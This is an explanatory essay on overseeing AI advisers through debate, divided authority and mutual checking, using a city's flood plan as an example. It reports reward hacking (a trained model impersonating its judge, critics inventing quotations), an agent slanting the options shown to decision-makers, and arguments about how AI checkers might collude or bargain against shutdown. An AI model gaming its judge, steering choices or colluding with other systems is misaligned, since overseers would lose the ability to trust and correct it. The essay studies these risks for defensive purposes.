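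*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy. A strong model solved programming or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

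Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, gained nothing from debate. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy, which has no critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with a critic present. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a ministry could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

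Rebuttals did not measurably change the verdicts. A ministry that wants to check a recommendation might therefore get most of the benefit of a full debate from a single critique by another vendor's AI system.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also found mixed results with AI judges. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this change was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve.

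Very weak judges may do better if the advisers work together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers tried to resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The cooperative format is also riskier if the advisers might collude, because it relies on the judge trusting their agreement.

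### Debates before human judges

People have benefited from debate more consistently. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, such as "mirror life". About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. The debaters knew far more about the subjects than the judges did, though they had no hidden document.

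| Subject | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate improved people's judgements and a single adviser did not. But in the second study, the debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. People's confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Among those who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate, 75% were right.

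Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the debate beforehand did not improve it further. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, warns that juries can amplify errors if the jurors share biases.

Debaters can exploit such biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. The debaters could not invent evidence. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early framing that might stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that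 used them, whether or not that side was right.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models, so the result does not show how much ordinary rhetoric matters. But a system rewarded in training for winning would search for effective tricks in much the same way. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue better for what they believe, which favors the truth only when their beliefs are correct. Carro and colleagues found that when AI judges discussed a debate before deciding, the discussion could work against the correct answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the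 figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

### Training systems to debate

If developers train a model against a fixed AI judge, the model may learn to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

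Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge gave it higher marks. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic trained alongside it, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. With training on the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because when the answers aren't known, developers would not know when to stop training.

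The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it got more reward for winning. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

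Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training with less computation by generating many solutions and selecting those that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's ratings made the solutions less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference, although the experiment covered only 28 questions across three subjects. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that critics that did not train with the solver worked no better than no critic. A fixed critic may be enough to check finished advice but too weak against a model that keeps learning to get past it.

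### What debate can protect from capture

Debate can make it harder for a biased adviser to win approval for a false claim, but only if somebody asks about that claim. The ministry's advisers might debate honestly whether to build an estate on farmland or on a flood plain while nobody asks whether renovating empty houses would be cheaper. In Irving and colleagues' version, a critic can propose a different answer, which helps if the question is where to house people, but not if it is which of two sites to use. A vendor that chooses the questions could therefore steer the ministry without winning any dishonest arguments. It could also gain influence by setting the word limits or choosing the judge.

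The judge also has to stay competent. Google DeepMind's report cites an argument by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate is useful only if judges meet a minimum standard of ability. Officials who spend years choosing between AI arguments might stop checking the facts themselves, as gpt-oss-20B did when it had a critic. The experiments by Carro and by Liu cannot show whether this happens, because each participant judged only one debate.

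Replacing the official with an AI judge would save time, which is why Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts. But the judge might share the debaters' errors, and the ministry would have to check its verdicts too. Officials could still judge some debates themselves and keep the right to add questions that neither adviser raised.

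## Dividing proposal, choice, action and oversight among systems

Debate can expose bad advice, but somebody still has to carry out the decision and check whether it worked. An AI system that wrote a plan, approved it, carried it out and reported on the results could hide a mistake or a bias at every stage. Divided authority gives these jobs to different systems or people, so each controls only part of the process.

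### A city's flood plan

Drexler calls his version the AI Agency Architecture. Suppose a city has to decide how to protect itself from a river that floods. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides such a task into four jobs:

1. **Proposing.** Several AI models compete to write plans and criticise each other's. One suggests higher walls, another restored wetlands upstream, and a third moving 300 homes. A critic points out that the walls would push water into the next town.
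2. **Choosing.** The city council picks a plan, with help from AI advisers that compete to find problems in the options.
3. **Carrying out.** Specialised agents compete for small tasks, such as ordering pumps or scheduling road closures, each with a budget and a deadline.
4. **Overseeing.** Other AI systems compare the spending and progress with the plan and the law, then report to the council, which can change the plan.

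A biased proposer could recommend an unnecessary wall, but it could not approve or build it. If an agent ordered overpriced pumps from a favoured supplier, the invoice would have to pass a check by a system that compares prices. Drexler does not treat human correction as a special problem for this design, because any sensible plan already includes ways to revise it. He points out that human organisations work much the same way, but the essay describes no test of the architecture with AI systems.

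The idea grew out of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that together could do anything a general AI system could do, including develop new services. Researchers had usually pictured it as a single mind pursuing a goal. On Drexler's view, agents are one kind of product that AI developers can supply, and AI progress does not depend on building agents.

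Drexler also argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The flood plan illustrates why this might be true. An agent that reroutes traffic during a flood has to act within seconds, but a council choosing a plan for the next 50 years loses little by taking a month to decide.

### Whether services can stay limited

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that dividing AI into services fails in one of two ways. Either the services lack the core of general intelligence and together cannot do the work that matters, or one of them has enough general intelligence to be dangerous by itself, and its developers face the whole alignment problem for that service. Soares also expects that when a system becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its alignment will.

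A model that can invent a better drainage system for a whole city must understand engineering, money, law and how residents will react, so it might also know how to get a bad plan approved.

Drexler argues that a service can have broad knowledge and still have a narrow task. A translation system, for example, translates better if it knows a lot about the world, but its job is still only to translate. He also expects the architecture to work with superintelligent components, so he does not think designers must choose between safety and capability. If one component has bad aims, the others are meant to catch it.

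The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the other components can recognise what a very capable one has done. If the proposer hides a weakness in a floodgate's design, the building agents may install the gate exactly as instructed, and the overseers may report that the work is on time and within budget. Dividing the jobs does not help if no critic can find the weakness, which is the same difficulty that obfuscated arguments create for debate.

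Drexler himself writes in a section heading that the advantages of services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling general agents. In other headings, he warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. Some buyers may also prefer a general agent. A city can divide a flood plan into tasks, but an investor who simply wants a system to make money may not care how it does so.

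### When several agents could each prevent the harm

How the designer divides a decision matters as much as how many agents share it. Under *k*-oversight, at least *k* agents must be responsible for each harmful outcome. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* defines an agent as responsible if, at some point before the harm, it could have followed a course of action that would have prevented all harm, whatever the other agents did.

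The simplest example has three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste into lake A or B, factory 2 into B or C, and factory 3 into A or C. They act in that order, and if two of them use the same lake, its fish die. Suppose factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C. Factory 3 will now kill the fish in one of those lakes whatever it does. Factory 2 could have chosen B, but factory 3 might then have chosen A, so factory 2 could not have guaranteed safety either, and nobody is responsible for the dead fish.

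One remedy is to combine some of the decisions. If a single company controls factories 2 and 3, it can always send their waste to the two lakes that factory 1 did not use. Combining factories 1 and 2 doesn't help in the same way, because factory 3 still acts last and their owner cannot control it. A city that splits its flood plan among too many agents could create the same problem, where each agent can truthfully say that it could not have prevented the disaster.

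Three more factories now open. Factory 4 borders the same lakes as factory 1, factory 5 the same as factory 2, and factory 6 the same as factory 3. Each lake then has four factories on its shore, and its fish die only if all four dump waste there.

Suppose Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber controls 2 and 5, and Green controls 3 and 6. After the first three factories have acted, there are two possibilities:

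- Each lake has one load of waste. Only two of the remaining factories border each lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads, and all the fish survive.
- One lake has two loads, another has one and the third has none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger, and its fish die only if both of the remaining factories on its shore use it. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent could save the fish by using another lake.

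Two agents are therefore responsible whenever fish die, which gives the company two-oversight. The company can get the same protection with only two agents, Pink for the first three factories and Purple for the last three. Pink can put one load into each lake, and then no lake can reach four loads. Purple can do the same with the last three loads, because the first three factories cannot have put more than two into any lake.

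Two-oversight does not protect the fish if Pink and Purple collude, because they may be the only agents able to prevent the harm. In general, *k* colluding agents could be exactly the *k* responsible ones, so protecting against them requires (*k* + 1)-oversight.

The company could protect the lakes against two colluding agents by leaving the first three factories with Pink and giving each of the last three to a separate agent. Pink could still prevent all harm by spreading out the first three loads. If it did not, two of the later agents could each save the endangered lake, so the fish would die only if Pink and both of those agents failed.

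| Who controls the factories | Agents able to prevent any harm that occurs |
|---|---|
| One agent controls all six | 1 |
| Red controls 1 and 4, Amber 2 and 5, Green 3 and 6 | At least 2 |
| Pink controls 1 to 3, Purple 4 to 6 | 2 |
| Pink controls 1 to 3, three other agents control one each | 3 |

*Peer Oversight* proves that if any division of the decisions gives *k*-oversight, some division among only *k* agents does too, and it gives an efficient method for finding one. For each point in the procedure, the method calculates the margin, which is the smallest number of avoidable mistakes that would make harm certain. If the margin at the start is less than *k*, *k*-oversight is impossible. Otherwise, agent 1 makes every choice where the margin is one, agent 2 makes every choice where it is two, and so on. A single choice can reduce the margin by at most one, so the procedure cannot reach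 harm without passing through each agent's choices, and each agent could have refused to let the margin shrink further.

By this standard, a majority vote may provide no oversight. If three agents vote at the same time and all support a harmful plan, none of them could have stopped it alone. Requiring unanimous approval would let each agent stop the plan, but it would also increase false alarms, and doing nothing can also be dangerous for a city on a river.

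The proofs cover what agents are able to do, and no experiments tested what AI agents actually do. Two agents built on the same model might both have the power to stop a harmful plan but overlook the same flaw in it. The proofs also assume that the designers can list the harmful outcomes in advance and that each agent knows what the others have already done. For example, an agent that could prevent a disaster by keeping its floodgate shut needs to know that the upstream gate is open.

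### Giving components different information

Keeping some information from a component can also make it a better check. Waites (2026) tested this in *Artificial Organisations* with a system for writing documents. One component, the Composer, drafts the text from source material. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic then judges whether the draft is clear, complete and well argued, without seeing the sources.

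A reviewer who has read the evidence may fill gaps in an argument without noticing them. The Critic cannot do this because it receives only the text of the argument. In a human organisation, this kind of separation depends on people following rules, such as the rule that a peer reviewer must not look up an anonymous author. Waites's system enforces the separation in software by giving the Critic no function that can retrieve the source documents, so no instruction or argument can make it read them.

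The Critic gives each draft a score out of 100. A draft that scores below about 85 goes back to the Composer with comments from both reviewers. Waites ran 474 writing tasks this way, of which 327 finished successfully at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator flagged 381 of the 733 documents it checked (52%) as containing at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 tasks with complete review records, the Critic's scores rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts.

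In one task, Waites asked the system to summarise the themes of a literature review, but supplied only a list of search results with titles, authors and short extracts. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer later produced an accurate list of the papers, which the Critic scored at 28 because it was not what the task required. In the next draft, the Composer refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored this draft at 85.

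Waites attributes the refusal to the structure and says nobody had told the system to behave this way. But the Composer's standing instructions forbade fabrication, and all the components had instructions to admit uncertainty instead of making things up. The reviewers may have made the Composer follow those instructions more closely, which would still be useful, but the case does not show that structure alone produced honesty.

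The totals are also hard to interpret. A coin toss would produce the same nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign that the Corroborator was discriminating between them. People did not independently grade the verdicts, and the rising scores came from the system's own Critic. Waites did not compare the system with a single model doing all the jobs, or with a Critic that had merely been told to ignore the sources. Waites acknowledges that the results call for such a controlled experiment. The system wrote much of the paper under Waites's direction.

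All the components ran on general-purpose Claude 4.5 models, so the design limited what each one could see and do, but not how capable it was. This is some evidence against the first half of Soares's objection, since general models can work in narrow roles. It provides little evidence about the second half, because none of the models was trying to escape its role.

The city could use the same method in its flood plan. A system that forecasts river levels doesn't need to know which company would build each wall, and withholding that information would make it harder for the system to favour one. But separation does not help if the source material is biased. If a contractor supplies the only survey of the riverbank, a system like the Corroborator will approve every claim that matches it.

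### Three branches for agents with different owners

A city can decide what its own systems may see, but it can't decide this for agents that belong to others. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for governing agents with many different owners. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the contracts, even if nobody can follow the reasoning of the agents that proposed them.

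The design has three branches:

- **Legislative.** Agents propose how to divide up a job, debate the proposals and rank them in a vote. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. Software then checks that the winning proposal respects a constitution written by humans.
- **Executive.** Agents bid for the resulting tasks. Software controls each step, and an agent must lock in a record of its work before anyone evaluates it, so that it cannot rewrite the record later.
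- **Adjudicating.** A panel of at least five people reviews the evidence when something goes wrong. It can freeze an agent, amend the constitution or order sanctions against the human owner to whom every agent is tied.

Each branch sees different information. The agents that make the rules can see how well past work went but not the internal details, while the agents that carry out the work can see the rules but not the debate behind them. The agents decide what work to do, and humans set the standards for evaluating it, including how quickly an agent's reputation changes.

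*AgentCity* gives people a later role than Drexler does. In Drexler's flood plan, the council chooses among the options before work begins. In *AgentCity*, humans set the overall goals and limits, agents decide how to meet them, and the human panel mostly steps in afterwards. This saves human time, but punishment cannot reverse damage such as flooding.

Most of this exists only as a specification. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the main experiments were still in progress. Ruan and Zhang had run only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. These studies showed that the planned simulation worked. The full experiment would put 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial from the start, through 200 rounds of shared work. Ruan and Zhang predicted that agents would finish more than 80% of their project milestones under the complete system and fewer than 40% without any governance.

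Even if the experiment succeeds, it will not test the human branch, because a program with fixed decision rules will stand in for the adjudicators. Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that the design has no defence if the adjudicators are compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

The four "clerk" agents that come with the system are a less obvious weakness. They cannot vote, but one runs the debates, another supplies the evidence that agents see beforehand, and another turns the winning proposal into a contract. The design limits their powers and records their actions, but its threat analysis assumes that they are trustworthy. The clerk that supplies the evidence could influence every vote by choosing it selectively.

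### Choosing what people get to choose from

The same problem can arise when people make the final choice. Suppose there are ten workable flood plans, and the council would rank them from best to worst if it saw them all. An AI system shows it only three. To get the sixth-best plan chosen, the system can show it alongside the ninth and tenth. The council will compare the three carefully and choose the sixth. By selecting which plans to show, the system could get the council to choose any of the ten except the worst two.

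The council can be captured this way while keeping its formal authority. Oversight of the later stages would not reveal the capture, because the city would be carrying out the plan that the council chose. *k*-oversight would not reveal it either, because that analysis starts from a fixed set of possible choices, which doesn't include a plan that never reaches the council.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this influence selection power. A system has it if it can decide which options to generate, which to show and how to describe them. They argue that in regulated fields with irreversible decisions, selection power is often a greater danger than poor reasoning or bad objectives. A system can pass every audit of its individual recommendations while consistently leaving out the options it does not favour.

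How developers train an adviser affects its incentive to manipulate its client. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised for results from advice optimised for results given the client's actions. If developers reward a flood adviser whenever damage falls, it can increase its reward by manipulating the council's choice of plan. If they reward it for accurately forecasting the damage under each plan, it gains nothing by influencing that choice. But Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal for the wrong reasons; for example, a vendor may sell more forecasts if they please councillors.

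Rival proposers offer some protection. If a second system can put its own plans directly before the council, the first cannot hide a good plan unless the second also leaves it out. The protection disappears if the city then uses a single AI system to cut 40 proposals down to three, since that system now chooses which plans the council sees. Proposers built on similar models may also overlook the same plan.

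De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work at the bank Santander, tried to take control of the menu away from the AI agent altogether. Their system works in four steps:

1. A program with fixed rules, which the agent cannot influence, generates more options than people will need.
2. The agent scores every option and explains its strengths and weaknesses, but cannot add or remove any.
3. A second program removes options that break the rules or score too low, keeps a variety of the rest and picks the final few by a weighted lottery. The agent cannot see the random numbers in advance.
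4. A final check blocks any option that lacks arguments on both sides, and puts the others in random order.

They tested the system on 15 tasks from three areas of banking, with an agent that tried to bias the options shown. With every safeguard working, the attacks still succeeded 45% of the time. Without the rule that requires variety, the figure was 57%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of attack:

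| Attack | Average success rate across all settings |
|---|---|
| Inflating the scores of a favoured option | 83% |
| Scoring every option just above the minimum | 75% |
| Varying scores to exploit the lottery | 34% |
| Slanting the explanations | 30% |
| Trying to change the order | 0% |

The attack's 83% success rate may understate the danger. Two of the twelve settings were so strict that they blocked every option, and the attack's failure rate matches the share of runs in those two settings. Inflating scores therefore probably worked whenever the system showed anyone an option.

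De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz argue that the design still succeeds in an important way, because the agent could make its favourite more likely to appear but could not guarantee it. That limit would be more useful to a bank making one decision than to a city making hundreds of related ones, since a system whose favourite is usually chosen can still steer the whole programme. The researchers removed safeguards only one at a time and never tested a system with none, so their results do not show how much protection the whole design adds. They also used a small pool of options, ran few trials of each combination, and had no real people choose from the menus.

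Fixing the rules for generating options also shifts that power to whoever writes them. If the city's program draws only on a catalogue of engineering works, moving homes away from the river will never appear as an option, however honest the agent is. The council can at least read and change such rules, which is harder with a language model's tendencies. The council can also keep the right to reject every option, which the Santander system treats as a normal result instead of a failure.

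### The limits of human approval

All these designs eventually rely on people who have limited time. Waites draws on James March and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1958 that nobody has the attention or memory to consider all the information relevant to a complex decision. Organisations cope by dividing the work, but every division creates reports, exceptions and requests for approval that somebody has to read.

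Suppose the flood agents ask the city engineer to approve 200 purchases and design changes a week. If she did nothing else for 40 hours, she would have 12 minutes for each. If faster agents sent her 2,000 requests, she would have 72 seconds. Checking how the agents fit together would take longer still. Ruan and Zhang point out that the number of connections in such a system grows with the number of services times the number of connections each has. If 500 services each connected to four others, she would have about 2,000 connections to inspect.

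If 99% of the requests an engineer reviews are sound, she will be right 99% of the time by approving everything. Even if she has time to check carefully, doing so will rarely seem worthwhile, and after a few months she may approve requests out of habit. A system trying to get one bad change approved could wait until she does, or put the change in a batch of routine ones. Ruan and Zhang warn that their accountability process becomes a "rubber stamp" if the adjudicators do not judge competently and in good faith.

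This account of habit is plausible, but tests of these designs do not measure it. *AgentCity* uses simulated adjudicators, and the Santander experiment assumes a human who is open to influence but still in charge. In the debate experiments, one AI judge checked much less on its own once it had a critic to rely on. People may react differently, and a flood engineer has more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

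To save people's attention, the city could ask them to approve only decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and use fixed spending limits for the rest. It would then have to watch for agents that split one large decision into many small ones. It could also add a few requests with known faults to the engineer's queue and count how many she catches, as long as nobody can act on them by mistake. If she starts to miss them, she has too many requests or too little help.

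Planted faults would not show whether the AI systems' shortlist omits good options. To check that, the council could ask a few engineers and residents, before they see the shortlist, to write down the plans they would consider. If moving homes appears on several of their lists but not on the shortlist, the council can ask which system or rule removed it.

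## Collusion among the systems that should check each other

Dividing authority over the flood plan among several systems protects the city only if those systems do not cooperate against it. If the purchasing agent overpays a favoured supplier, and the system that checks invoices approves the payment in return for some favour, the council will see nothing wrong in the accounts. This is collusion, which differs from a shared blind spot because the checker has noticed the fault but does not report it.

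Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, and Yudkowsky thinks they cannot.

### What makes a checker report

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and their opposites, which disrupt it. Each condition affects what a system can expect to gain by reporting a fault or by keeping quiet.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Effect on a system deciding whether to report |
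|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Each extra system might report first, which makes silence riskier |
| The scheme survives if one system reports | One report exposes the scheme | A report is worth making only if it changes the outcome |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Similar systems can expect the same choice from each other, while an opponent may gain from exposing them |
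| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Systems that can talk can offer each other a share and agree on a story |
| Repeated decisions that all can see | Single decisions, little visibility | Systems that meet again can reward silence and punish reporting |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge | A system that knows little about the others cannot count on their silence |

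The condition about a single report affects which voting rule to choose. If the city stops a payment only when most of its checkers object, a lone objector can't stop it and has no reason to speak up. If one objection is enough to send the payment to a human, any checker can defeat the collusion, but there will be more false alarms.

Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Rival proposers improve the range of answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models that treat each problem afresh give more stable results. If so, designers need not give up much to prevent collusion.

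Suppose a checker finds a fault and values the possible outcomes as follows: 10 points if all the checkers keep quiet and the scheme succeeds, −10 if it keeps quiet and another checker reports the fault, and 1 if it reports the fault itself. If *q* is the probability that all the others keep quiet, the expected value of keeping quiet is 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is more than 1 only if *q* is above 0.55. The designer aims to keep *q* below 0.55.

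### Twenty systems or twenty copies

Suppose 20 systems have all noticed the overpriced pumps, and each keeps quiet with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 95%. If they are five copies each of four different models, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The number of independent decision-makers therefore matters much more than the number of systems.

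For any one of the 20 independent systems, the probability that the other 19 all keep quiet is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. That is below 55%, so reporting is the better choice. As the systems realise this, each becomes less willing to keep quiet, which makes silence even riskier for the rest. Confidence in the others' silence can also reinforce itself. If every system is sure that the others will keep quiet, silence is worth 10 points to each and none has a reason to report. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends largely on what the systems expect of each other.

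Copies have good reason for such confidence, because each can expect the others to do whatever it does. Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, but thinks some constraints would work even on copies. Designers can limit communication between copies so that they cannot coordinate on anything they have newly learned, and deny them a shared clock so that they cannot time joint actions. Auditors can also save a system's state and rerun it many times in altered circumstances to see when it would deceive them, which makes keeping quiet risky for any system that might be in one of these reruns.

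### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks the 20 systems could act together without being copies of each other. Each could consider the range of systems it might be dealing with, work out how they would probably reason, and cooperate if enough of them were likely to cooperate in return. They would not need to exchange messages if they could predict each other well enough. If every system's silence depends on its prediction that the others will stay silent, their decisions are not independent, so the 36% figure does not apply and adding systems may not lower *q*.

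Systems with different goals can also collude. They only need some outcome that all of them prefer to being caught, and Yudkowsky thinks nearly any set of goals allows such a bargain. The exception is a pair with exactly opposite goals, where at least one system might have a reason to expose the other. But he believes developers have far too little control over goals to build such a pair, because they train large networks without understanding what is inside them.

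On this view, people cannot join the bargain because they cannot predict the systems well enough to know which ones would keep an agreement. Yudkowsky says that if they could, they would not need an elaborate arrangement of many systems. They could make a deal with one system, or build one they knew would cooperate.

Designers may also be unable to block every route to cooperation. A designer may set up circumstances in which reporting seems to be each system's best choice. But if the systems all prefer that none of them report, and are much more capable than the designer, they may find a strategy the designer did not consider. Yudkowsky regards it as hubris to assume they won't.

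He also objects that looking for deception in other systems requires an AI to understand minds, adversaries and deception, the subjects he would least like an untrusted AI to think about. He thinks the odds would be better, though still poor, with a single system that thought only about one engineering problem and an alarm that sounded if it began to think about minds.

Yudkowsky concedes that people might get weak AI systems not to cooperate with each other. He then asks what those systems could do to protect the world from much stronger ones that somebody else might build six months later.

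### Why the danger may peak near the end

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument by imagining a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. At first the sociopaths belong to warring factions, which helps the children. The children also use a treasure chest to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. Rewards for reporting therefore depend on people keeping control of the rewards.

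AI systems also have more reason to collude when they have more to lose. Suppose people use misaligned systems to help design an aligned superintelligence. If the project succeeds, human control becomes permanent and the misaligned systems never get another chance at power. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect these systems to search hardest for ways to collude just before the work is finished.

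In the earlier calculation, this means raising the value of a successful scheme, say from 10 points to 100. Silence is then worth about 32 points (0.38 × 100 − 0.62 × 10), even among 20 independent systems. People would have to offer more than 32 points for a report. The systems would also have to believe that people will still give the reward once human control is secure and people no longer need the help.

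Yudkowsky and Soares add that a monitor clever enough to recognise another system's tricks might itself betray people. They also ask what people would do after catching a system cheating, since people wouldn't learn from that how to build an honest one.

The argument about timing is strongest if control becomes permanent in one recognisable step and the systems know when it is coming. If people improve their defences through thousands of small tasks, and no system sees how its own task fits in, the systems may have no obvious moment to act. Drexler's proposal relies on something close to this arrangement.

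### Drexler's answer

Drexler replies that even a superintelligent system can have a narrow, time-limited task. It could design a floodgate better than any engineer while working for only an hour, on that design alone, with no memory of earlier jobs. It would have little opportunity to bargain with the system that checks its work, and no later contact with that system through which to benefit from a deal.

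Drexler also says that his critics have the harder claim to defend. They say that highly capable systems will collude however people arrange them, so a single arrangement that prevents collusion would prove them wrong, even if other arrangements failed. He thinks their mistake has done harm, and quotes Paul Christiano's 2015 remark that fears of collusion had led people to dismiss many otherwise promising approaches.

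Drexler argues that even if the systems developed dangerous goals and guessed that others like them existed, they would also guess that people had built systems unlike them, including judges and auditors with opposing tasks. They would then have reason to think collusion too risky.

Drexler would use the bounded systems to prepare for stronger ones built later. The bounded systems could design defences, plan how to deploy them, and run exercises in which one group of systems looks for ways to attack and another looks for ways to stop the attacks. People would act first and could commit large resources in advance. A more dangerous system could later make any plan, but would have little power to carry it out.

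This answer has two weak points. First, a system that does a short task and keeps no memory can't collect a later reward for colluding, but if it cares about what happens in the world, it can benefit without being present. Second, people may not use a safe arrangement even if one exists. Many buyers want agents that remember past work, run for days and use the internet, and the large language models behind those agents learn from much of the same text. Drexler acknowledges this overlap in knowledge but treats it as the loss of one safeguard among several.

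### Rivals or partners

Much of the dispute is about whether systems with different aims would treat each other as rivals. Suppose two AI systems both want to control the city's budget for their own purposes. Each scores 1 if it ends up in control and 0 if it doesn't. If they join forces against the council and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected score of 0.5. If people shut both systems down, each gets 0. Both therefore do better by working together than by being shut down, even though their aims are incompatible.

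The two systems would be indifferent between the coin toss and being shut down only if each rated the other's success as bad as its own was good. The coin toss would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being shut down. Yudkowsky endorses this argument, which implies that giving two systems different goals is not enough to make them oppose each other as mutual checking requires.

The opposing view is that such a partnership lasts only until one partner can overpower the other, and that both can foresee this. A system that expected to be the weaker partner, with a 10% chance of ending up in control, would value the alliance a tenth as much as full control, so it would do better to accept any offer from the council worth more than that. On this view, people are also possible allies, and systems that are even partly aligned with them might prefer their side. But a deal with people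 needs trust in both directions, and Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems will be much better at predicting each other than people are at predicting them.

The disagreement therefore rests on several questions that evidence could help to settle:

- Can AI systems predict each other's choices well enough to rely on silence without having arranged it?
- Can people keep the systems' memory, communication and knowledge limited while still getting useful work from them?
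- Do the systems have goals that reach beyond their tasks, and would a reward for reporting influence them?
- Can systems too weak to collude build adequate defences before much stronger ones arrive?

### Collusion over prices

Economists have studied a simpler form of collusion in simulated markets. Two sellers both profit from high prices, but each could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, much as a checker could gain by reporting what the others conceal. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments in which Fish and colleagues had language models set prices. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Older pricing algorithms could do the same, but they often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them.

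Sellers can do this without exchanging messages if they expect to meet again. Suppose a seller earns 10 a round while both keep prices high, 15 in the round when it undercuts its rival, and 6 in every later round because the rival retaliates. Let δ be the value it places now on a unit of profit in the next round. Keeping the price high pays if

δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) ≈ 0.56.

An impatient seller, with a lower δ, will undercut its rival. Any seller that knows there is only one round will also undercut, because the rival can't retaliate. Drexler prefers single decisions for this reason.

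In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences between agents break up such collusion. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Each agent received data on its own price, sales and profit, and instructions on how far ahead to plan. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
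| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
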